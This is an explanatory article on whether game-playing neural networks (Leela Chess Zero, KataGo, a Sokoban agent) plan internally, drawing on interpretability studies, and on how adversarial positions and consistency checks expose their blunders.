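# The robustness of learned look-ahead in game-playing networks to adversarial positions

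## What do "look-ahead", "amortized planning" and "robust" mean for a game-playing network?

A game-playing neural network takes a position in a game such as chess or Go and estimates which moves are strong and who is likely to win. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017 and which reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Such programs normally pair the network with a search, which is separate code that tries out continuations before each move. But the networks play well even without the search, and researchers have found signs that some of them internally represent future moves while computing the current one. Look-ahead means using information about future moves to choose the current one. It is called learned, or internal, look-ahead when it happens inside the network rather than in a search program.

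Other researchers have found positions and opponents that make very strong programs blunder. Together, the two findings raise the question of whether learned planning still works when someone chooses the position or opponent to make it fail.

### Some Go and chess

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is called alive, because the enemy would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group that cannot escape capture is called dead, even while its stones remain on the board. Much of the skill in Go is telling early whether a group is alive or dead. The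 cyclic attack, the best-known attack on Go programs, targets this judgment by leading the program to form a ring of stones and overlook its capture.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for every point on the board they occupy or surround, and the second player gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, which introduced the open-source program KataGo). Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer rules score the board automatically (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*), so a doomed but uncaptured stone can stop the territory around it from counting. The superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position, because otherwise some games would never end.

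A chess puzzle is a position with a single winning move for the side to play. Its solution is the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give one in which White puts a knight on a square where a pawn takes it, Black's only reply, and then checkmates with a rook. After one move White seems to have thrown away a knight. The sacrifice makes sense only in view of the rook move, which is why puzzles are useful for studying look-ahead. (A "move" here is one turn by one side.)

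### The network, the search and the training loop

AlphaZero's policy network and value network are two parts of a single network. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write the whole network as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position, p is the move probabilities, v is the value, and θ is the set of numbers that training adjusts.

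The search program is Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. It grows a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move it has tried, by repeating four steps:

1. Selection. From the root, the program walks down the tree, favouring moves with a high average value so far, a high policy probability and few earlier tries.
2. Expansion. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it.
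3. Evaluation. The value network scores the new position. Older programs played the game out at random from there, hence "Monte Carlo", a name that Wu calls a misnomer for the newer ones.
4. Backup. The program adds the score to the running average of every move along the walk, and adds one to each move's count.

When the search reaches its limit, the program plays the move it has tried most often. Researchers measure search effort in visits, meaning positions the program examines before a move. With one visit there is no search, and the move comes straight from the policy network. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training, and Wang and colleagues tested KataGo with as many as ten million visits.

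Suppose the policy network favours a capture that loses a queen three moves later. Once the walks reach the loss, the capture's average falls and the remaining visits drift to other moves. The visit counts at the root thus usually hold a better opinion than the one the policy network started with, and AlphaZero's training loop feeds that opinion back into the network. The program plays games against itself, which is called self-play, starting from a network with random settings. For each position it stores the share of visits π(a) that each move a received and the final result z of the game. Training then adjusts θ to make this quantity small:

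l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the value towards the game's actual result. The sum over all moves pulls the policy towards the search's visit shares. The last term keeps the numbers in θ from growing too large. The updated network guides the next round of searches, which supply better targets, and the cycle repeats. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go, training a separate network for each game. The training method carries over between games, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game cannot play another well.

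### Planning paid for in advance

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes much the same loop as a slow expert teaching a fast apprentice. The expert is a search that works out strong play from one position, but its findings don't apply to any other position. The network is the apprentice, and by fitting the results of many searches it learns to generalize to positions that no search has examined. *BRExIt* (2022), a paper on modelling opponents, calls the apprentice "a distillation of previous MCTS searches". *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) starts from the same division of labour.

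Amortized planning means that the program does the planning during training, and the network later gives its answer in one pass. How much planning fits into one pass depends on the game and on the search the network imitates. For Hex, a connection game, Anthony and colleagues trained a network to imitate a search with 10,000 simulations per move on a 9-by-9 board. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. That search was a fairly weak teacher, however, because it evaluated positions by random playouts.

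In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play chess using 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a leading engine that searches. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. It could not have done this by memorizing positions, because nearly every chess game soon reaches positions that no training set contains. But the network fell short of Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation remains out of reach.

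A compressed record loses some information, and the loss function does little to control where. Training minimises an average over the positions that self-play produces. The squared error between z and v can never exceed 4, so if a kind of position turns up once in a million, a network that misjudged every instance as badly as possible would raise its average value error by at most 0.000004. Training would do almost nothing to correct the mistake. The value output is more vulnerable to such errors than the policy output because, as Wu notes, the policy gets a rich target at every move while the value gets one noisy win or loss per game.

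To counter this, AlphaZero and KataGo both add random noise to the policy at the root, so that self-play includes moves the program would not usually choose. Wu observed in informal tests that with noise alone, an odd but good move might get only a very shallow search, and so made KataGo try any such move a minimum number of times once it had begun to explore it. Self-play also gives some reason for optimism, because the opponent is always as strong as the program and exploits any weakness it can find. Wang and colleagues grant that self-play tends to remove easily discovered exploits, and that idealized versions of it provably converge to unexploitable play. But the proofs apply only to the idealized versions, and an opponent that shares all of the program's blind spots will rarely steer the game into one.

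### Three systems under one name

"AlphaZero" and "Leela" can each mean a network or a whole program. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine built on AlphaZero's design, and Ruoss and colleagues measured both programs with and without search. Elo is a rating computed from game results. A player rated 400 Elo above an opponent should score about ten of every eleven game points. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move of the solution was correct.

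| System | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | none | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full program | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | none | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full program | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
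| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | none | 2299 | 95.4% |

Search adds almost 700 points to AlphaZero's policy network and more than 550 to Leela's. ("None" is slightly generous to the value networks. To pick a move with one, a program has to score the position after each legal move, which is a look-ahead of one move outside the network.)

Internal look-ahead happens within the network itself, without a separate search algorithm. To show it, a researcher has to find future moves represented inside the network and show that its choice of move depends on them. Strong play is not enough evidence. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn to play forks from their shape on the board, without representing anything that happens afterwards. They report evidence of look-ahead in one of Leela's policy networks,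 with the search removed.

Most attacks on Go programs, by contrast, target a network combined with MCTS. A successful attack alone does not show whether the network contained any internal look-ahead or, if it did, whether the look-ahead failed.

### Average strength and the worst opponent

Elo ratings and puzzle scores are averages over the opponents and positions that happened to be in the test. Robustness concerns the worst case. For a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the standard measure is exploitability: how much a player loses against the best possible opponent, compared with perfect play. In the notation of Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, slightly simplified, a player with strategy π has exploitability

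δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

Here v* is the result that perfect play guarantees, b(π) is the best response (the opponent strategy that gives π its lowest result), and v(π, b(π)) is π's result against it. In games where one side moves first, researchers average over moving first and moving second. The two values of v* then cancel, so researchers don't need to know them.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Choosing each option a third of the time guarantees an average of 0, so v* = 0. Suppose a victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of the rounds and loses 25%, a gain of 0.25 per round. Always playing rock gains 0, and always playing scissors loses 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and the victim's exploitability is 0.25.

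Suppose a researcher who does not know this trains an attacker, and training stops at a mixture of 60% paper and 40% rock. That attacker wins 40% of the rounds and loses 25%, a gain of 0.15 per round. This shows that exploitability is at least 0.15, but the true value could be higher. If training had got stuck on rock, the attacker would have broken even and the victim would have looked unexploitable. A trained attacker's results therefore give only a lower bound on exploitability. In Go, researchers have to rely on such bounds because the game has roughly 10^172 possible positions and nobody can compute the best response.

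Exploitability has another drawback in chess and Go. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line that an opponent can force is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since the best opponent beats both every time. Any real Go program must have weak spots because perfect play cannot be computed, so how hard they are to find is more informative than whether they exist.

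An adversarial position is a legal position chosen or altered to make the network blunder. An adversarial policy is a way of playing trained to beat one particular victim, however well it plays against others. The policy is the more demanding attack, because it has to reach the bad position by legal play against a victim that picks its own moves. Wang and colleagues make this point against another group's attack from about the same time, which added two chosen moves to a Go game. The altered record implied that the victim had just chosen a poor move, and an attacker who could dictate the victim's moves would have simpler ways to win. The objection is fair if the aim is to win games, but an altered position can still be good evidence of what a network misjudges.

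Wang and colleagues also give a test for whether an adversarial policy is exploiting a weakness or is just a better player. The adversary should beat the victim but lose to some ordinary opponent that the victim beats.

### Three tests of robustness

Because exploitability is so uninformative for Go, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness in three more practical ways.

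Human robustness means that the program makes no game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. The formal definition uses an all-knowing observer who may hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer chooses when the person steps in because the person would otherwise have to foresee the program's failures. The better result must be intentional because beginners often waste moves capturing stones that are already lost, and may escape a trap that way without understanding it.

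Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games while using no more compute per move than the victim. Each successful attack sets an upper bound on this quantity, equal to the compute used to train that attacker. Retraining the victim from scratch would produce an opponent that wins half the games, so for a 50% win rate the minimum can't exceed the compute used to train the victim. The smaller the fraction of that compute an attacker needs, the less robust the victim is. The test assumes that attackers can run the victim's network on any position but can't read its weights, because otherwise they could copy the victim and win half the games without any training.

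Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's win rate against an attacker rises as the victim gets more thinking time. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues let the victim play a copy of itself whose thinking time stays fixed. If extra thinking time helps much less against the attacker than against the copy, search is not fixing the weakness. A program can do well on this measure and still do badly on others. Some of the defended Go programs they tested recovered fairly well with more search against certain attackers, but those attackers took little compute to train and won because the programs made blunders that a human would have avoided.

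## Do these networks look ahead without running a search?

### What strong play can show

The chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained play well enough to make internal look-ahead plausible. They are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The training positions came from 10 million games on the chess website Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning after that move. The network learned to predict this estimate from the position and the move. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction, without trying out any replies.

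Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in the training data. Larger networks solved more of the puzzles. A network with 9 million parameters solved 88.9%, one with 136 million solved 94.5%, and the largest solved 95.4%. The network receives the new position before each of its turns, so it never has to store a plan between moves.

The network's rating fell from 2895 against humans to 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games that programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In overwhelmingly won positions, many moves share the top score, and the network can switch between winning plans without completing any. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the rated program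 used some search. They also warn that opponents might find weaknesses by playing the network repeatedly, because it nearly always plays the same move in the same position.

None of this settles how the network gets its answers, since it could match many of Stockfish's estimates by recognizing patterns, as with the knight fork. In an experiment that bears on this indirectly, Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Looking ahead presumably takes several computational steps in sequence, so a network with few layers should do poorly. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. Depth clearly matters, but complicated pattern recognition needs depth too, and neither explanation predicts the dip at four layers. To learn more, researchers had to examine a network's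 internal computations.

### A future move inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues studied a policy network from Leela Chess Zero, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates all the lists. The score of a move depends only on the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. This suggested that if the network represents a future move, it might do so in the activations at that move's squares.

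To find positions in which look-ahead was likely, they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions were at least three moves long. They removed every puzzle in which a tiny network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the solver's moves more than a 10% probability, since such moves are probably easy to spot. They also removed every puzzle in which Leela gave any of the solver's moves less than 50%. The opponent's reply had to be fairly obvious too, since otherwise the third move would depend on what the opponent chose. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before the filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

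Their main tool was activation patching, which measures how much a network's output depends on the activations in one place. The knight sacrifice from the introduction shows how it works. White's knight goes to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4.

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the knight move.
2. Make a small change to the board that spoils the solution, and run the network on the altered board. Here the change is on h6, which lies on the same file as h4 and so matters to a rook attacking from there.
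3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but at one square in one layer, replace the activations with those from the altered board. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Compare the probability of the knight move with its original value. A large drop means that the replaced activations held information on which the choice depended.

The change in step 2 has to be subtle. A program tried hundreds of small edits per puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and kept those that cut the probability of Leela's best move below 10% while hardly affecting the tiny network. An edit that spoils the move for an obvious reason, such as a pawn that now guards the landing square, would affect both networks.

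In the early layers, the square that matters most is h6, where the boards differ. In the late layers it is g6, where the knight is about to land and where the network reads off the move's score. In the middle layers it is h4, even though no piece lands there until the third move. The same pattern holds across the whole set of puzzles. Replacing the activations on the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. As a control, Jenner and colleagues took the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares in each puzzle. Its average effect was 0.55, which would turn 50% into about 37%.

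If the choice of the first move depends on information stored at the third move's square, the network has to move that information between squares. In a transformer, attention heads do this. Each head gives a weight to every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, and this network has 360 heads. When the researchers patched the heads one at a time, a head in layer 12, labelled L12H12, had by far the largest effect. It often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, or from h4 to g6 in the example. The researchers then set only the weight for that pair of squares to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 (from 50% to 18%, for example). The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network must have other routes as well. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had much less effect than zeroing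 the single weight.

Other heads seem to compute what the future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. If the third move brings a rook to h4, blocking the information that the rook heads carry away from h4 should hide what a rook there would attack. In puzzles with more than three moves, blocking the heads for the right piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, made little difference.

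Patching shows that a square holds something important, but not what it is. For that the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a particular fact from a network's activations. Theirs predicts where the third move will land. Leaving out a constant, it computes

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁)

Here t₁ and t₃ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, h_y is the list of activations at square y, and U and V are learned matrices. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities, and the formula has the same form as the one an attention head uses to compute its weights. On puzzles held out from its training, the probe identified the right square 92% of the time from the activations after layer 12. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random parameters reached only 15%, so the probe is not solving the puzzles by itself.

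A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, and patching can flag a square for reasons unrelated to a future move. Together, the two methods make a convincing case for look-ahead, at least for these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues reasonably excluded puzzles that Leela failed to solve, because when the network prefers another move, nobody knows which line to look for inside it. The results therefore describe look-ahead only when it succeeds. They don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, or what goes wrong when it misses a win. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) later investigated those failures in the same network.

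The filter also favoured sacrifices. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, and in those puzzles L12H12's link between the third and first moves mattered less than all its other weights combined. The tests followed a single line of play. Comparing several lines, which is closer to what a search program does, was left for later work.

### How far ahead, and along how many lines

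In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied how far ahead the same network looks and how many lines it considers. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares differ. Head L12H12 mattered most in 112 puzzles, while no single head stood out in 123 puzzles. L12H12 also had a larger effect when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer had a larger effect when it didn't.

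The main result is that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead, meaning the player's own fourth move, but the evidence weakens with distance. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where that move follows an exchange on another square, and almost none in 11233 puzzles, where it recaptures on the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz found the same ordering for the third move, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances rather than learning a separate rule for each. At the seventh move, the ordering held only partly, the patching effects were small, and a probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Seven moves looks like the limit of what these methods can detect, and the network doesn't reliably look that far ahead.

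Probes could identify the landing squares of the opponent's moves quite accurately, but patching those squares had little direct effect on Leela's choice. Cruz suggests that the network uses this information indirectly, in a way that patching misses.

To test for alternative lines, Cruz needed positions in which Leela divided its probability between two first moves, with at least 30% on each and a clear continuation after both. These and several other conditions cut four million puzzles to 609. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other, as one would expect if the prospects of each line count for or against its first move. The effects were modest, though, and the groups that Cruz reports in detail contained between 36 and 111 puzzles.

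A newer Leela network also seems to consider several lines at once. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the network's layers with approximations built from features that people can often interpret, such as "the opponent's queen threatens mate here". They removed features and looked at how the move probabilities changed to trace which features support each candidate move. The pathways for different candidates ran largely in parallel.

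Lin and colleagues' main example is a position in which White's queen can checkmate by capturing on h7. The network gave this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. The pathway for the queen move included the white bishop's control of h7, which the checkmate relies on. They trace the misjudgment to features that gave too much weight to defence. A mate in one requires no look-ahead past the next move, so the error was in how the network weighed information it already had.

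Cruz leaves open whether the network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching. The two may be hard to separate, since a pattern such as "sacrifice, capture, decisive move elsewhere" is itself a short plan. The known mechanisms depend heavily on the type of position, which matters more for robustness than this distinction does. If a head contributes mainly in one family of sacrifices, its success there is weak evidence about how it performs in other positions.

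### A plan in a Sokoban agent

Researchers have a fuller account of learned planning in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player must push every box on a walled grid onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

The agent, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has three layers that run three times before every action, and a memory that carries over from one action to the next. Leela's policy network learned to imitate the results of a search, whereas DRC learned by trial and error from rewards, with no search to copy and no built-in model of what its actions do. Even so, it behaves a little like a planner. Showing it the first position ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7%.

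In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) call this planning only if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They began with probes that predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, with "never" as an option for both. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that the agent's memory holds for that square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself. When their predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly join up into routes from boxes to targets.

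To test whether the agent acts on these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers then edited its memory during play, adding the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and the probe's pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of the same size with patterns from untrained, random probes.

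| Edited route | Patterns from | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own path | random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Path of a box | trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Path of a box | random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results of the random edits varied widely between probes, so the 56.2% for boxes in layer 1 is the least convincing number here. The layer 3 results are hard to explain unless the agent acts on the routes.

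Extra computation improves the plan itself. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. With each round, the routes in its memory matched its later behaviour more closely. They also tested versions of the agent saved during training. The better the probes could read a version's plans, the more additional levels it solved when given the extra rounds.

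The routes seem to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. This is called bidirectional search. In some examples, the agent drops a route that turns out to be blocked and finds a longer one. But Bush and colleagues worked out the shape of the algorithm mostly by looking at examples.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the mechanism behind those examples in another DRC network. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid laid over the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction, so the plan can be read without a probe. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others the steps after that, so one square can store two pushes in different directions at different times.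 Wiping the stored contents of the path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels picked at random and 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

From the network's weights, they worked out how a plan forms:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent switch on a few squares of path next to each.
2. Other weights extend each path a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour straight lines and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
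3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a path also carry these values back along it, which erases the dead end and lets another branch grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The erasing step is a form of backtracking, and the researchers tested it by forcing the negative values to be positive. This change stopped the neighbouring piece of path from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels. In one level, the resulting plan ran through a wall. Four other networks, trained separately, also developed the same kinds of channels and weights.

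This is the closest we have to a complete description of learned planning in a game-playing network, and it also explains some failures. The network trained only on 10 by 10 boards. On a simple zig-zag corridor level, which can be made any size, it succeeds up to 15 by 15 and fails at every larger size. (The network's own output layer only fits the training size, so on larger boards a small probe reads off its moves.) It fails because the signal for a path in the path channels weakens as the path gets longer, and on a large board the signal dies out after 10 to 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. Larger multipliers could leave the plan stuck on a wrong path, with activations changing chaotically from step to step.

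The network's procedure is sensible, but it learned to plan only as far ahead as its training levels required. Lengthening a corridor was enough to reveal this limit, without an elaborate attack.

The network usually picks the shorter of two routes, but only because a short path tends to connect first. When Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly built paths, each two squares from completion, it chose a route of 13 squares over one of 7. The training reward included a small penalty for every step, yet the path channels don't track length. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also switch the network to a different plan, and they can't yet explain why.

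### Ladders in Go

There is much less evidence for Go. The most detailed study concerns ladders, which are long forced chases. The attacker leaves a group with a single liberty, the defender extends it to get a second, and the attacker reduces it to one again. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the whole group. If one of the defender's stones is already in the way, the group can connect to this "ladder breaker" and escape. Beginners can learn to read ladders because every move is forced, but ladders have long been difficult for Go networks.

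In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) studied Leela Zero, an open-source Go program (a different program from Leela Chess Zero), with its search switched off. KataGo would have been a stronger choice, but its input includes information about ladders, so it has less to compute itself. Du made 50 pairs of positions that were identical except for a ladder breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

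Patching traced much of this difference to one channel in the early layers of the network, which has 40 layers with 256 channels each. Copying channel 118 from the position with the breaker to the one without, in the first five layers only, produced 79.9% of the full effect. Copying the next most important channel produced 15.7%. Information in this network can travel at most two points across the board per layer, and channel 118 registers the breaker about as early as that limit allows.

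Another test suggests that channel 118 detects stones lying in a certain direction rather than recording a chase played out inside the network. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that no ladder remained, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but channel 118 stayed almost the same. Other parts of the network may use the channel's output when there is a ladder to evaluate. This shortcut would work for simple ladders without representing any of the moves in between.

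How the network builds channel 118 is still mostly unknown. Du traced 154 contributing parts, which together accounted for only about 40% of the channel's effect. The network judged ladders less well when the starting chain was shorter or longer than the two lengths in the test set. Du suspects that long ladders are rare in training, since strong players seldom play them out.

Unlike the chess researchers, Du did not train a probe to read future moves or patch the squares of a known best line. The study covers one tactical pattern, the ladder, in artificial positions, and mostly ladders running in one direction. Most of the Go attacks target KataGo, which is a different network, so evidence from Leela Zero may not carry over to it.

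## Can meaningless or unfamiliar changes to a position mislead the network?

The evidence for look-ahead inside Leela comes from puzzles that the network solves. Other researchers have searched for positions where a network fails, by making changes that should not matter or setting up boards unlike those in training. These tests use single positions, without a trained opponent.

### Adding pointless stones in Go

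In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for Go positions that a program plays correctly until one or two pointless stones are added. They took positions from recorded games and added either a single stone or one stone of each colour, without changing whose turn it was.

In their main example, Black can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1. After the researchers add stones at B19 and P1, far from the fight, KataGo with 50 visits plays E11 instead. That move saves four black stones but gives up a much larger gain, a mistake even amateurs can see.

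Lan and colleagues call a stone meaningless if playing it changes the chance of winning by at most 0.1 compared with passing. They also require the stone to lie in territory that clearly belongs to one side, where people can easily see that it achieves nothing.

Since nobody knows the true chance of winning in most Go positions, the researchers used a stronger program, KataGo with 800 visits, as a checker. KataGo relies on a network that the added stones might also mislead, so they made it examine the best move from the original position. A changed move counted as a blunder only if it lowered the chance of winning by at least 0.5 by KataGo's estimate. The tested program's original move also had to remain good after the stones were added, and the new move had to be bad in the original position too.

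A typical game offers about 600,000 altered positions, far too many to check with 800 visits each. The researchers cut the cost in two ways. They worked backwards from the end of each game, because a point where a stone still gains something late in the game was probably worth playing earlier too, and they could skip it from then on. They also used the network's own quick answer to discard most candidates. Suppose the aim is to mislead the value network. Let v be its estimate and V the checker's, for the original position s and the altered position s′. A successful attack needs

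|v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5 and |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1,

and together these imply

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.4.

The checker has already computed V(s), so one run of the network shows whether s′ is worth checking. This step removed more than 99% of candidates, and the whole search was usually over a hundred times faster than checking them all.

With two added stones, the search found a blunder by KataGo's policy network in 92% of 99 games and a badly wrong estimate by its value network in all of them. Three weaker Go programs blundered in 96% or 97% of games. Lan and colleagues then let KataGo itself run a small search, and tested it on 19 self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. The table shows the share of games in which they found at least one failure.

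| KataGo's visits | Blunder, one stone | Blunder, two stones | Wrong value, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

These percentages count games rather than positions, so they can suggest that altered positions fool the network more often than they do. If only one altered position in 100,000 fooled the network, and such positions were scattered at random, 99.8% of games with 600,000 candidates would still contain at least one. The search for blunders ran KataGo's network about 128,000 times per game on average, so nearly all of the added stones failed to fool it. The method also misses some failures because it detects a mistake only when the checker gets the position right. A position that fools KataGo even with 800 visits and a hint doesn't count.

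Three amateur players reviewed 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after more thought and discussion. They could confirm every blunder the network made without search but only 70% of those it made with search, because search tends to remove the obvious mistakes and leave subtler ones.

Part of the cause is that Go networks receive the most recent moves as input along with the board, and the added stones look like the latest moves. When Lan and colleagues gave KataGo E3, a point close to the fight, as White's last move, the network found E1 without any search, so it could find the right move with the same stones on the board. (Chess networks sometimes fail in a related way, solving a puzzle internally and then playing another move.) Reliance on the last move doesn't explain every failure, because averaging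 the network's policy over two different move orders only reduced the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

Lan and colleagues studied the Go networks of 2022 and could not steer a program into these positions during a game. Other researchers later did so using trained opponents.

### Checks that don't need the right answer

Lan and colleagues needed a checker to decide which move was right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did without one by comparing a program's answers for positions that must have the same value. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

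They tested Leela with 400 visits, which is enough for superhuman play. Three of the checks used 400,000 positions from master games. The fourth rotates or reflects the board, which works only in positions without pawns or castling, so they generated 200,000 artificial positions for it. The table shows how often Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 or 0.5, on the scale from −1 to +1.

| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
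|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The failures are rare, but some are severe. In one master game, Leela recommended moving Black's rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. Once the rook had moved, Leela put the chance at 0%, because the move lets White checkmate.

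The network alone is much less consistent. With one visit, playing the recommended move changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 3.2% of positions, about a hundred times the rate with 400 visits. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 visits reduced the number of failures by only a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures deliberately. They started with random positions without pawns, kept those where rotating the board changed the evaluation most, and recombined and altered them over 20 rounds. At 1,600 visits, random sampling found changes of more than 0.5 in 0.05% of positions. Three runs of the guided search found such changes in 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.5%.

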